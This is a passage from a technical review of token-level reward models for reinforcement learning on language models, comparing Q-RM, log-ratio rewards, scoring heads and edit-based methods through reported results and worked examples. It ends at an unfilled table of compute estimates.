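Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. QA-Feedback asks a model to answer questions about a text. Chen and colleagues trained the scorers on its 17,835 human preference pairs and used three other reward models to rate the policies' answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Q-RM had the highest average with both algorithms:

| Method | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average |
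|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with DPO-RM | 0.477 | 0.680 | 0.532 | 0.563 ± 0.06 |
| PPO with Q-RM | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.555 | 0.596 ± 0.04 |
| REINFORCE with DPO-RM | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.539 | 0.558 ± 0.06 |
| REINFORCE with Q-RM | 0.545 | 0.681 | 0.549 | 0.592 ± 0.07 |

Most of Q-RM's gain is in relevance. DPO-RM scored higher than Q-RM on factuality with REINFORCE, and the two were almost equal with PPO. The reported standard errors are larger than the differences between the averages, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

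For general instructions, the team trained on 52,712 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0. With REINFORCE, Q-RM achieved the best length-corrected win rate, 27.07%, followed by the ORM at 26.53%. With PPO, PGG beat Q-RM on both the length-corrected win rate (26.46% to 26.05%) and the uncorrected one (28.93% to 27.24%). These gaps are small, but they contradict the abstract's claim that Q-RM "consistently outperforms all baseline methods".

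### Better rankings, worse policies

Developers often choose a reward model by testing how accurately it picks the better of two answers. By that test, Q-RM is the weakest of the three models that Chen and colleagues compared on RewardBench:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 96.6% | 61.8% | 78.8% | 87.2% |
| DPO-RM | 94.7% | 59.4% | 77.8% | 84.7% |
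| Q-RM | 92.9% | 56.1% | 71.4% | 82.2% |

The same pattern appeared in mathematics. Q-RM was less accurate than the ORM and DPO-RM at ranking preference pairs from the GSM8K test set, but the policy trained with it solved the most problems, so choosing a reward model by ranking accuracy would not have led to the best policy.

Chen and colleagues plausibly explain this by noting that ranking tests score whole answers, while reinforcement learning updates individual tokens. For example, a scorer might give 0 to every token of the right pen solution. In the eleven-token wrong solution, it might give −5 to the first 14 and +1 to each of the other ten tokens. The wrong answer then has the higher average, +0.45, so the scorer ranks the pair incorrectly even though its only penalty is on the mistake. Another scorer could rank the pair correctly by penalising the full stop after the mistake, which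 would give the policy a much less useful signal.

It is less certain that Q-RM's token scores are better in this sense. Chen and colleagues show examples from GSM8K in which Q-RM gives a high reward to a correct "0.05" and a low one to an incorrect "$135", but they chose these by hand. Unlike Nikulkov, who did so for TCRM, they don't test how often Q-RM finds the first error in a solution. They also list as a limitation that they didn't test Q-RM at inference time, for example by using it to choose among finished answers.

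Their measurements of the policy offer some indirect support. After PPO with Q-RM, a Llama-2-7B policy wrote fewer low-scoring tokens but hardly any more high-scoring ones. They suggest that the tokens it sampled were already likely, which left more room to suppress bad choices than to promote good ones. In the pen example, 12 already has a probability of 0.8, so most of the improvement must come from avoiding 14. Because Q-RM itself supplied the scores, these measurements show how the policy responded to the rewards but can't establish that the rewards were right.

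Ranking accuracy can also mislead for reward models that don't score tokens. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers judges that write their verdicts as text. In one experiment, successive checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter judge supplied rewards for policies trained on 40,000 prompts, and the most accurate checkpoint wasn't necessarily the best source of rewards.

In another comparison, a policy that learned from a specially trained judge, which reasoned before giving its verdict, peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy that learned from the untrained version of the judge was at 542 at that step. For judges that answered without reasoning first, training the judge helped throughout. Ranking accuracy and policy gains can therefore diverge for reasons other than token credit, so a good policy from an inaccurate ranker is weak evidence of better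 token credit.

### Reception and the case against single tokens

In their 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues repeat Q-RM's argument without testing it. They describe Q-RM's rewards as independent of the policy and say it resolves the conflicts in log-ratio rewards. Wu and colleagues left Q-RM out of their comparison of P2T with other token-level methods.

A more general objection is that single tokens may be the wrong unit for credit. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) accepts that every token has a well-defined expected return, but argues that it can be very hard to estimate. When a reasoning step's effect is spread over many tokens, each token's share is small compared with the randomness in the final result, and the number of samples needed to detect that share grows with the square of the number of tokens. For a ten-token step, each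 token needs about 100 times as many samples as the step as a whole would, and there are ten tokens to evaluate instead of one step.

The argument is weaker when a mistake is concentrated in one token, as in the pen example. It also concerns estimates made by sampling continuations, whereas Q-RM learns patterns across thousands of answer pairs. But a Q-value that barely changes from one token to the next will also be hard to learn from comparisons of whole answers.

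The same paper points out that token credit depends on how the tokenizer divides text. One tokenizer might treat "133" as one token and another might split it into three, which changes the number of decisions and the return attached to each. Small wording changes that preserve the meaning can have the same effect.

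## Does learning to generate harm the reward signal?

Policies trained with Q-RM solved more mathematics problems than policies trained with log-ratio rewards, but the two reward models differed in more than separation. Chen and colleagues also give a direct argument against log-ratio rewards, which has four steps:

1. A log-ratio model computes a token's reward from the probability that the model would write that token.
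2. A probable token isn't always a good one, because a model can be confidently wrong.
3. The rewards of a poorly trained model therefore reflect its confidence as well as the quality of the tokens.
4. A scorer whose outputs don't have to be probabilities avoids this distortion.

This argument doesn't cover a network with separate text and scoring heads, where the worry is conflicting gradients.

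### Confidence and change

The second step is true, but the third doesn't follow from it. A log-ratio measures how much training has changed a probability, not how high the probability is. Suppose that before preference training, a model completes "4 × 3 =" with 14 with probability 0.95 and with 12 with probability 0.05. Training shifts these to 0.60 and 0.40. The wrong answer is still more likely, yet with $\beta$ = 0.2 the reward is −0.09 for 14 and +0.42 for 12. If training had left the 0.95 unchanged, the reward for 14 would be zero.

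The objection fits rewards without a reference model better, and those may include Q-RM's own logits.

Part of the objection still holds when training is imperfect. An error whose probability hasn't changed gets a reward of zero, the same as a harmless token, so the reward doesn't discourage it. Such errors can also be slower to unlearn when the model gives them high probability. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That is 0.05 for a wrong token with probability 0.95 and 0.80 for one with probability 0.20. If the training data show the error but no better continuation from the same point, the initial gradient against the more probable error is sixteen times smaller. A linear scoring head has no such factor. The difference disappears if the preferred answer has the right token at that point, because the combined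 gradient then raises the right token's logit and lowers the wrong token's without the $1-p$ factor.

Side effects of training on other tokens can also distort the rewards, and only experiments can show how much.

### The gap that needed explaining

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared log-ratio models trained with DPO against models with a scoring head. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on three collections of preference pairs. The scoring head was more accurate in only 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the same collection, but in over 90% on pairs from other collections. Across the settings with distribution shift, the log-ratio models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

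Two further experiments tested two kinds of change separately. In one, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. The scoring head did better in both. The source of the answers also shifts during reinforcement learning, as the policy changes.

Lin and colleagues also used each reward model to choose between a Gemma 2B policy's answers, then trained the policy on those choices with DPO. After two rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scoring head but only to 11.1% with the log-ratio model.

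*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives a result in the same direction but with weaker controls, because the models it compares differ in training data as well as design. An 8-billion-parameter DPO model used as a log-ratio scorer averaged 55.4, while four models with scoring heads averaged 61.9 to 70.0.

### Learning to check without learning to write

Before Lin and colleagues' paper, researchers had already conjectured that log-ratio models have a harder task to learn than scoring heads, because raising the reward of a correct answer means raising the probability of writing it. If correct answers are hard to write but easy to check, a log-ratio model would seem to have to learn to do both, while a scoring head only has to learn to check them.

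Razin and colleagues prove that this explanation is wrong. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Their proof constructs a log-ratio model with exactly this margin. One way to build it is to start from the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and normalise:

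$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\times\begin{cases}e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the model compares two answers. Every correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ more than every incorrect one, so the model ranks every such pair correctly. But its probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

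Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and $\beta$ is 0.01, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. A reward margin of 0.1 then requires making a correct answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. The new model always ranks correct answers to this problem above incorrect ones, but still solves it only once in about 45,000 attempts.

Razin and colleagues extend the result to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its probability of answering correctly shrinks no faster than polynomially as the prompt gets longer. If the probability shrinks faster than that, increasing it by a constant factor doesn't make the model efficient, so a perfect verifier can remain an inefficient generator.

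The theorem's factor doesn't depend on the prompt, but it can be enormous. A margin of 1 at the same $\beta$ gives $e^{100}$, which makes the bound too loose to rule anything out. Perfect ranking needs only a margin above zero. The theorem also shows only that such a model exists, not that training will find it.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles tested what the reward models learn in training. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The preferred answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the vertices that didn't form one. Both reward models started from Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, and learned from 1,000 such pairs.

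On 200 new graphs, the log-ratio model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the scoring head 98.0%. The team then had the log-ratio model write one answer for each training and test graph, and none of the 1,200 answers was a Hamiltonian cycle. A random ordering has only a 1 in 181,440 chance of tracing any particular cycle, so this sample could easily miss a modest improvement in generation. The result still counts against the conjecture, because the model learned to rank pairs almost perfectly while solving none of the graphs.

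Similarly, in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the log-ratio model that was best at selecting solutions was the worst at writing them.

### How one update spreads to other answers

To look for a cause other than the double job of generating and scoring, Razin and colleagues trace how a single training step on one preference pair changes the reward of an answer outside the training set. They simplify the mathematics by holding the hidden states fixed and training only the output layer.

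For the scoring head, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_c}-h_{y_r}\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after a complete answer and its prompt, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the model gets better at ranking the training pair. In words, the new answer's score rises if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. The wording matters only through the hidden state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

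The log-ratio update is messier. It compares every token in the new answer with every token in the two training answers. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient. For a new token $a$ in context $\bar s$ and a training token $b$ in context $s$, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(b\mid\bar s)+\sum_v\pi(v\mid s)\,\pi(v\mid\bar s).$$

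The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The last term measures how similar the next-token predictions are in the two contexts. The update adds the comparisons with the chosen answer and subtracts those with the rejected one. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, most likely when each would be plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are. So an update that raises the reward for one wording can lower it for another with the same meaning.

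For example, a prompt might ask whether the model agrees with a statement, where each possible answer is one token. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3, and "certainly" and "nope" 0.1 each. One training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The log-ratio update raises the logit of "yes" by one unit, lowers that of "no" by one unit, and leaves the other two unchanged. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, every log-probability also falls by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 units.

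In the scoring-head example, the hidden states after the four answers are (1, 0.2) for "yes", (−1, 0.2) for "no", (0.9, 0.3) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.1) for "nope". The first number broadly represents agreement. Subtracting the hidden state for the rejected answer, "no", from that for the chosen answer, "yes", gives (2, 0). The dot product of this difference with each hidden state gives the change in that answer's score. The units of the two columns aren't comparable.

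| Answer | Change in log-ratio reward | Change in scoring head's reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen in training) | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| no (rejected in training) | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| certainly | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| nope | −0.2 | −1.6 |

Both models learn the training pair. The scoring head also learns to score "certainly" above "nope", but the log-ratio model changes both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't learn which is better.

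Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token answers with fixed hidden states. If both models can fit the training data and the learning rate is small enough, the log-ratio model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, no matter how long training lasts or how informative the hidden states are. The scoring head eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever the maximum-margin separator does. This separator is the linear rule that best separates chosen from rejected hidden states in training.

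The proof's assumption that hidden states are fixed matters a great deal. In ordinary training, the model can also change the hidden state before the answer, and a change that favours "yes" may also make "certainly" more likely if the output layer represents the two words similarly. The proof excludes this effect, but Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments.

### The paraphrase test

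The first of these experiments closely resembles the example. Each prompt was a question about whether a language model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, then tested them on 40 others and on reworded answers. The figures are averages over four small language models, with three runs of each.

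| Answers | Prompts | Scoring head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The log-ratio model had learned something that systematically favoured the wrong paraphrase.

The wording probably made the result more extreme. Both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My response would be", and two of the four original disagreeing answers begin with "My judgement". Training therefore lowered the probability of opening with "My", which also lowered the scores of the agreeing paraphrases. The reworded disagreeing answers begin with "I lean toward", an opening no training answer used. The result still supports the claim that log-ratio models depend on exact tokens, since the same overlap did not affect the scoring head. But 2% is a poor guide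 to how log-ratio models handle paraphrases in general.

### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong mathematical solutions. They tested the reward models on data from the same dataset as the training pairs and on data with two kinds of shift. A "token-level shift" kept the subject but changed the wording. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. For RewardMATH, the researchers used the mathematics part of RewardBench. A "domain shift" changed the subject, from chat to mathematics and code or from mathematics to chat and code.

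The table gives accuracy in percent, then the margin, which is the average gap between the two scores in a pair, divided by the spread of that model's scores.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 / 1.01 | 64.6 / 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 / 0.98 | 60.2 / 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 / 0.81 | 72.0 / 0.73 |
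| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 / 1.60 | 97.2 / 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 / 1.67 | 51.5 / 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 / 0.76 | 51.7 / 0.60 |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the log-ratio models trained on mathematics were nearly perfect on the same dataset but at chance on another mathematics dataset. The scoring heads lost no accuracy on that second dataset. The log-ratio models trained on chat scored 73.7% on it, so these models judged unfamiliar mathematics worse after training on mathematics than after training on general conversation.

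In the third row, by contrast, log-ratio models trained on chat beat scoring heads by ten points on other subjects. Most of that lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics questions, where log-ratio models scored 73.7% and scoring heads 51.3%. Log-ratio models also led on code, 83.0% to 75.4%, and tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, they again led on code, 74.0% to 60.4%, while both kinds were close to or below chance on chat. Razin and colleagues don't explain why log-ratio models sometimes generalise better across subjects. Lin and colleagues' shifted datasets covered chat and summarisation, so their results don't conflict with these.

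The UltraFeedback results fit the token explanation less neatly than the summary suggests. Translating the answers into French lowered the scoring heads' accuracy from 75.2% to 64.5%, but the log-ratio models' only from 64.6% to 61.6%. If dependence on exact words were the whole problem, the log-ratio models should have lost more, because translation replaces nearly every word. The results on paraphrased answers did fit the explanation, with the scoring heads about eleven points ahead. Razin and colleagues also attribute the ten-point gap on the original test set to dependence on exact words, arguing that new answers from a familiar source are mostly familiar content in new words. That is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data.

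Scoring heads had wider margins in every row. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that when a reward model's scores are close together, the policy's gradient becomes small and reinforcement learning slows down. However, the margin doesn't depend on which answer scored higher, and a wide margin doesn't help the policy when the worse answer scores higher. On RewardBench's mathematics questions, the chat-trained heads had a margin of 1.09 but ranked the pairs barely better than chance.

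#### Other possible causes

Razin and colleagues tested two more explanations using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A log-ratio model uses hidden states from throughout the answer, while an ordinary scoring head uses only the last one, so they trained a head on the average of all the hidden states. They also trained a log-ratio model without its reference model. Neither change altered the pattern. Chen and colleagues also object that the reference model introduces uncertainty and outlying rewards. It may do so for individual tokens, but removing it didn't make the log-ratio model rank answers like a scoring head.

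The team also tried reward models that use the probability of a "Yes" verdict as the reward. These behaved much like scoring heads. They ranked all the paraphrases in the agreement test correctly, and after training on RewardMATH they reached 91.8% on the shifted mathematics set, compared with 51.5% for log-ratio models. Their reward is still a next-token probability from a language-model head, so the weakness appears when the reward comes from the probabilities of the answer's own words, not whenever it is computed from generation probabilities.

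### From whole answers to single tokens

All of these experiments rank complete answers, and Razin and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate steps to future work. But the log-ratio model's token scores add up to the answer's score, so if the model ranks a paraphrase wrongly, at least some of its token scores must be misleading. A correct total doesn't show that the token scores are right, because their errors can cancel.

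The scoring head that Razin and colleagues tested scored each answer once, at the end, so its good generalisation there is almost no evidence that a head can score every token well. Nikulkov found that the earlier outputs of such heads are often close to noise. Q-RM also differs from the head they tested because it adds up token scores, as a log-ratio model does. If its logits come from a language-model head, it could have a similar dependence on exact tokens, since that layer has separate weights for each token.

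The Hamiltonian cycle experiment could have tested the scores of single tokens. An invalid route fails at the vertex it reaches along a missing edge, so a good token score should drop there. But Razin and colleagues reported only whether the model ranked the complete routes correctly.

Some direct evidence suggests that individual log-ratios are unstable during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of token rewards over a DPO run and found that the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. Stopping training at a different time would therefore change which tokens get the most credit or blame. The overlap can't be used to judge which checkpoint was right.

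### A reply from 2026

The most direct reply to the case for separation comes from a team that includes three of Q-RM's developers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, agree that log-ratio models assign credit badly, but blame the training target instead of the log-ratio. Ordinary training constrains only the total for a finished answer, while reinforcement learning asks for the score of every part. They keep the log-ratio and train it on every partial answer. Their model, IPVRM, averages the log-ratios so far,

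$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})},$$

and learns to push this average above a margin $m$ at every token of a right answer and below $-m$ at every token of a wrong one. This is the copied label of Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers, applied to a log-ratio.

The team tested the models on ProcessBench and used them to train policies. Each cell in the table gives the average F1 score on ProcessBench, followed by the trained policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

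| Base model | Q-RM | Log-ratio with DPO loss | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 38.2 / 13.7 | 27.8 / 14.0 | 39.1 / 16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 / 33.4 | 42.4 / 34.3 | 45.6 / 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.3 / 4.2 | 27.5 / 4.5 | 34.0 / 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.7 / 9.2 | 31.9 / 8.8 | 38.3 / 9.9 |

On three of the four base models, Q-RM was better at finding errors than the ordinary log-ratio model, a kind of evidence that the original Q-RM paper lacks. But changing only the log-ratio model's training target made it match or outperform Q-RM. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that generation probabilities are unsuitable as rewards.

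ProcessBench solutions are also formatted differently from the solutions the reward models learned from, so dependence on exact tokens may have contributed to the ordinary log-ratio model's poor scores. The same models scored nearly the same when they picked the best of several solutions in the familiar format, so that test would have revealed almost none of the difference in their ability to find errors. With Qwen3 8B, the averages on that test were 47.3% for Q-RM, 46.7% for the DPO version and 46.8% for IPVRM.

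The policy results are less clear. Q-RM didn't repeat the large lead over log-ratio rewards that it had in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and policies trained with it did slightly worse than those trained with the DPO version on three of the four models. However, the log-ratio runs used GRPO and included checked outcome rewards, while the Q-RM runs used REINFORCE. GRPO with outcome rewards alone averaged 14.5, 33.5, 4.2 and 9.8 on the four models, so adding the ordinary log-ratio rewards helped on two and hurt on the other two.

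Gao and colleagues also used the reward model's language-model head to extend the policy update. The head scores every possible next token at once, so the update can include likely tokens that the policy didn't sample. Adding this to IPVRM raised the Qwen3 8B policy's score from 36.3% to 37.7% and the other policies' scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points. With less reliable log-ratio models, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 points, but the resulting policies were still weaker than those trained with IPVRM.

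Even IPVRM's scores for individual tokens are hard to defend as estimates of credit. Its training fixes the average log-ratio, but the policy update uses the change in the running total. In the pen example, the ideal average after "4 × 3 =" would be 1.2, the log-odds of a 77% chance of success, and after the 14 it would be −2.9. The total would fall from 4.8 to −14.7 at the 14, a suitably large penalty. But to keep the average at −2.9, every later token must lower the total by another 2.9, including tokens that add no new error.

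Gao and colleagues tested the token scores on 500 mathematics problems. They cut each solution at a random point, took the five most likely next tokens, and had the policy finish the solution once from each. The correlation between a token's score and whether its continuation succeeded was 0.02. The running total of the scores was a better predictor of success, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A single continuation is a noisy test, and most tokens don't decide the outcome of a long solution, so even perfect token scores would show a weak correlation. The team therefore describes the scores as a local training signal, not an estimate of long-term success, and relies on checked outcomes to measure long-term success.

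## Costs in labels and computation

Log-ratio models, Q-RM and IPVRM learn to score tokens without labels for individual tokens. Other designs need people or a stronger language model to mark where an answer went wrong. These labels cost more per answer but carry more information.

### Labels from people

The most direct way to get token-level labels is to have a person mark the faulty text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues collected feedback on sentences and short spans. An annotator reading the wrong pen solution would mark the first 14, which is almost exactly what a token-level reward needs. The work is slow because the annotator has to find the error, not just notice that the final answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who tested Q-RM on the QA-Feedback dataset from that project, consider such annotation too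 expensive to use at scale.

PRM800K's annotators labelled whole reasoning steps rather than individual tokens. The step "4 × 3 = 14" gets one label, so annotators don't have to decide which of its five tokens caused the error. Step labels seem to help considerably, since the models trained on them scored far higher than the others in Nikulkov's comparison on ProcessBench.

### Turning an edit into token rewards

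A strong language model can replace the annotator by correcting a wrong answer with as few changes as possible. The changed tokens then show roughly where the answer went wrong.

*TLCR* (Yoon et al., 2024) applies this to ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both answers, with instructions to work out why people preferred one and to make minimal changes to the other. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest list of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected answer into the edited one. Tokens the edit removes or replaces get a negative label, tokens it introduces get a positive one, and all others are neutral.

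For the wrong pen solution, the edit would probably be:

> 4 × 3 = **12**. 20 − **12** = **8**. Answer: **8**.

Both 14s and both 6s in the original therefore get negative labels. Only the first 14 is a mistake. The other three tokens follow from it, but the edit distance can't separate a mistake from its consequences. The label on the second 14 is misleading, since writing "20 − 12" right after "4 × 3 = 14" would contradict the previous step.

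A discriminator that starts from Llama-2-7B learns to predict $D$, the probability that a token is positive given the text before it. Its training target is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. The reward is

$$r_t = 2D - 1.$$

If $D$ is 0.1 for the first 14 and 0.5 for each token in "4 × 3 =", the rewards are −0.8 and 0. PPO accounts for future rewards, so the penalties for the three later tokens also count against the first 14, which partly makes up for the flaw in the labels.

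On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, Llama-2-7B policies scored 4.68 after PPO with whole-answer rewards and 5.04 with TLCR. Rounding the token rewards to −1, 0 or +1 gave 4.89. To check whether the gain came simply from adding text written by GPT-4, Yoon and colleagues trained a whole-answer reward model on the edited answers paired with the originals. The resulting policy scored 4.21, so the edits apparently helped because they located the errors.

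Training the policy required both positive and negative rewards. Without the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer answers because they collected more positive tokens, and without the positive rewards it wrote shorter answers because they incurred fewer penalties.

TLCR used 40% of the preference dataset's 112,000 training pairs for its reward model, so it needed about 45,000 edits from GPT-4. On test data, the discriminator agreed with GPT-4's labels 81.4% of the time. Yoon and colleagues found token labels too fine-grained to collect from people directly, so this figure doesn't show how well the discriminator or GPT-4 agrees with people.

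#### Probabilities from a model that rewrites

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLMEC, a method that uses Claude 2 to produce training examples for the reward model. Claude 2 receives a question, a correct worked solution and the policy's wrong solution. It finds the first wrong step, then rewrites the wrong solution with minimal changes. A smaller language model learns both tasks from these examples and serves as the reward model.

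This reward model has no scoring head. The reward for a token is the probability that the model would write it when producing the corrected solution, minus 0.5:

$$r_t = \text{clip}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(a_t \mid \text{question, correct solution, policy's solution}, a_{<t}) - 0.5,\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\big).$$

Token rewards are limited to between −0.1 and 0 in wrong solutions, and between 0 and 0.5 in right ones. Suppose that after "4 × 3 =" the reward model gives 12 a probability of 0.95 and 14 a probability of 0.03. In the wrong solution, the reward for 14 is −0.47 before the limit is applied and −0.1 after. The tokens "4 × 3 =" have high probabilities because a minimal edit copies them, so their rewards are 0. In a right solution, the reward for 12 is 0.45. The second 14 may not receive a penalty, because the reward model predicts it after text that already contains the first one.

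RLMEC is joint in its output because its rewards come directly from generation probabilities. Its reward model is given a correct solution before scoring, which weakens the objection that a model can be confidently wrong. But this means every training problem needs a worked solution, not just a final answer, even after Claude has finished its rewrites. Claude rewrote answers for only a sample of the 118,088 mathematics examples and 15,732 other questions in the training sets. Neither the RLMEC paper nor the TLCR paper reports what its edits cost.

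The edits helped RLMEC's policy mostly by giving it text to imitate. Besides the token rewards, the policy trains on the rewritten solutions with a text loss that gives extra weight to the changed tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method from their 13-billion-parameter version:

| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
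| Without token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Without the imitation loss | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Removing token-level supervision from RLMEC lowered accuracy by less than one point on every benchmark except GSM8K, where accuracy rose slightly. Removing the imitation loss caused accuracy on GSM8K to collapse. A developer who has already paid for edits may get most of the edits' value from ordinary fine-tuning. With 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on the policy's right answers and the reward model's rewrites averaged 38.12% in mathematics, compared with 38.23% for full RLMEC. With 13-billion-parameter models, the gap was larger, with fine-tuning averaging 42.96% and full RLMEC 44.31%.

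### Synthetic errors, answer pairs and checked answers

Developers can insert errors into correct text instead of searching for existing ones. For example, changing the 12 in a correct solution to 14 produces a wrong solution and a token label with almost no work. TLDR, a token-level reward model from Fu and colleagues (2024), learns from synthetic errors of this kind, as does TOPL, the summarization method trained on swapped months. However, the inserted errors may not resemble those the policy makes.

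Labels collected for other purposes may also be useful. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector that marks hallucinated tokens and suggests that the same approach could supply token-level rewards.

Answer pairs need one judgement each, and checking final answers needs only an answer key. Log-ratio models and Q-RM both learn from such data, so the saving in labels comes from learning on preferences or outcomes, not from training a scorer jointly with a generator. Q-RM needs no token labels, which Chen and colleagues present as an advantage. It is an advantage over PRM800K, but not over the log-ratio models in their experiments, which learned from the same pairs as Q-RM.

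Labels that are easy to assign can still require a lot of generated text. Q-RM samples 108 answers per problem, which comes to roughly 810,000 for GSM8K's training set, and filtering left only one pair for every 18 answers. By comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained their log-ratio models on about 264,000 solutions.

The price of a label also limits how often a reward model can learn from the policy's latest answers. PRIME's main run sampled 1,024 answers in each of 592 rounds, or about 606,000 answers before filtering. Comparing that many final answers with an answer key takes very little computation. Editing them all with GPT-4 would take about 13 times as many edits as TLCR used. TLCR's discriminator learns from a fixed dataset, and Yoon and colleagues list its possible mismatch with the policy's answers as a limitation.

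### Networks and forward passes

One forward pass gives an output at every token, so scoring every token takes no more computation than scoring the whole answer with a network of the same size. The designs differ in how many networks they need, how large those networks are, and whether the scorer is still being trained.

- **PPO with an ORM** uses four networks: the policy, the critic, the reference model for the KL penalty, and the ORM. The ORM reads each answer once.
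- **PPO with a frozen log-ratio model** can need five, because the scorer has a reference model of its own. Scoring an answer takes two passes.
- **PRIME** uses three when it runs without a critic: the policy, the reward model and the reward model's reference. Scoring takes two passes, and the reward model then trains on the same answers.
- **Q-RM** uses four networks with PPO and two with REINFORCE. Scoring takes one pass.

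The last case needs only two networks because it uses REINFORCE, since an ORM with REINFORCE also needs only two. Chen and colleagues use a version of REINFORCE with no critic or KL penalty.

A log-ratio reward needs a reference model, which adds a forward pass but doesn't have to take up extra memory. In Reinforced Token Optimization, the policy starts from the scorer's reference model, so one frozen copy can serve both the reward and the KL penalty. If developers train the scorer with LoRA, as Chen and colleagues did, they can switch off the added weights to recover the reference model.

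#### A worked estimate

The next figures are estimates, not measurements. They assume that:

- a frozen network takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, and a network in full training takes 16, to hold its weights, its gradients and the optimizer's records;
- a forward pass costs one unit of computation per token for every billion parameters, and a training update costs three, because the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass;
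- the critic and the KL reference are the same size as the policy, and each answer gets one update.

These estimates leave out prompts and temporary storage. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter ORM, the sizes in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, PPO needs 242 GB for the networks: 48 for the policy, 48 for the critic, 6 for the KL reference and 140 for the ORM. Each token takes 97 units of computation: 3 to generate it, 3 for the reference, 3 for the critic, 70 for the ORM, and 9 each to update the policy and the critic.

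The table shows the same calculation for other designs and for the case where every network has 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives memory, then units of computation per token. The log-ratio rows include a separate copy of the scorer's reference model.

| Training set-up | 3B policy, 70B scorer | All networks 8B |
|---|---|---|
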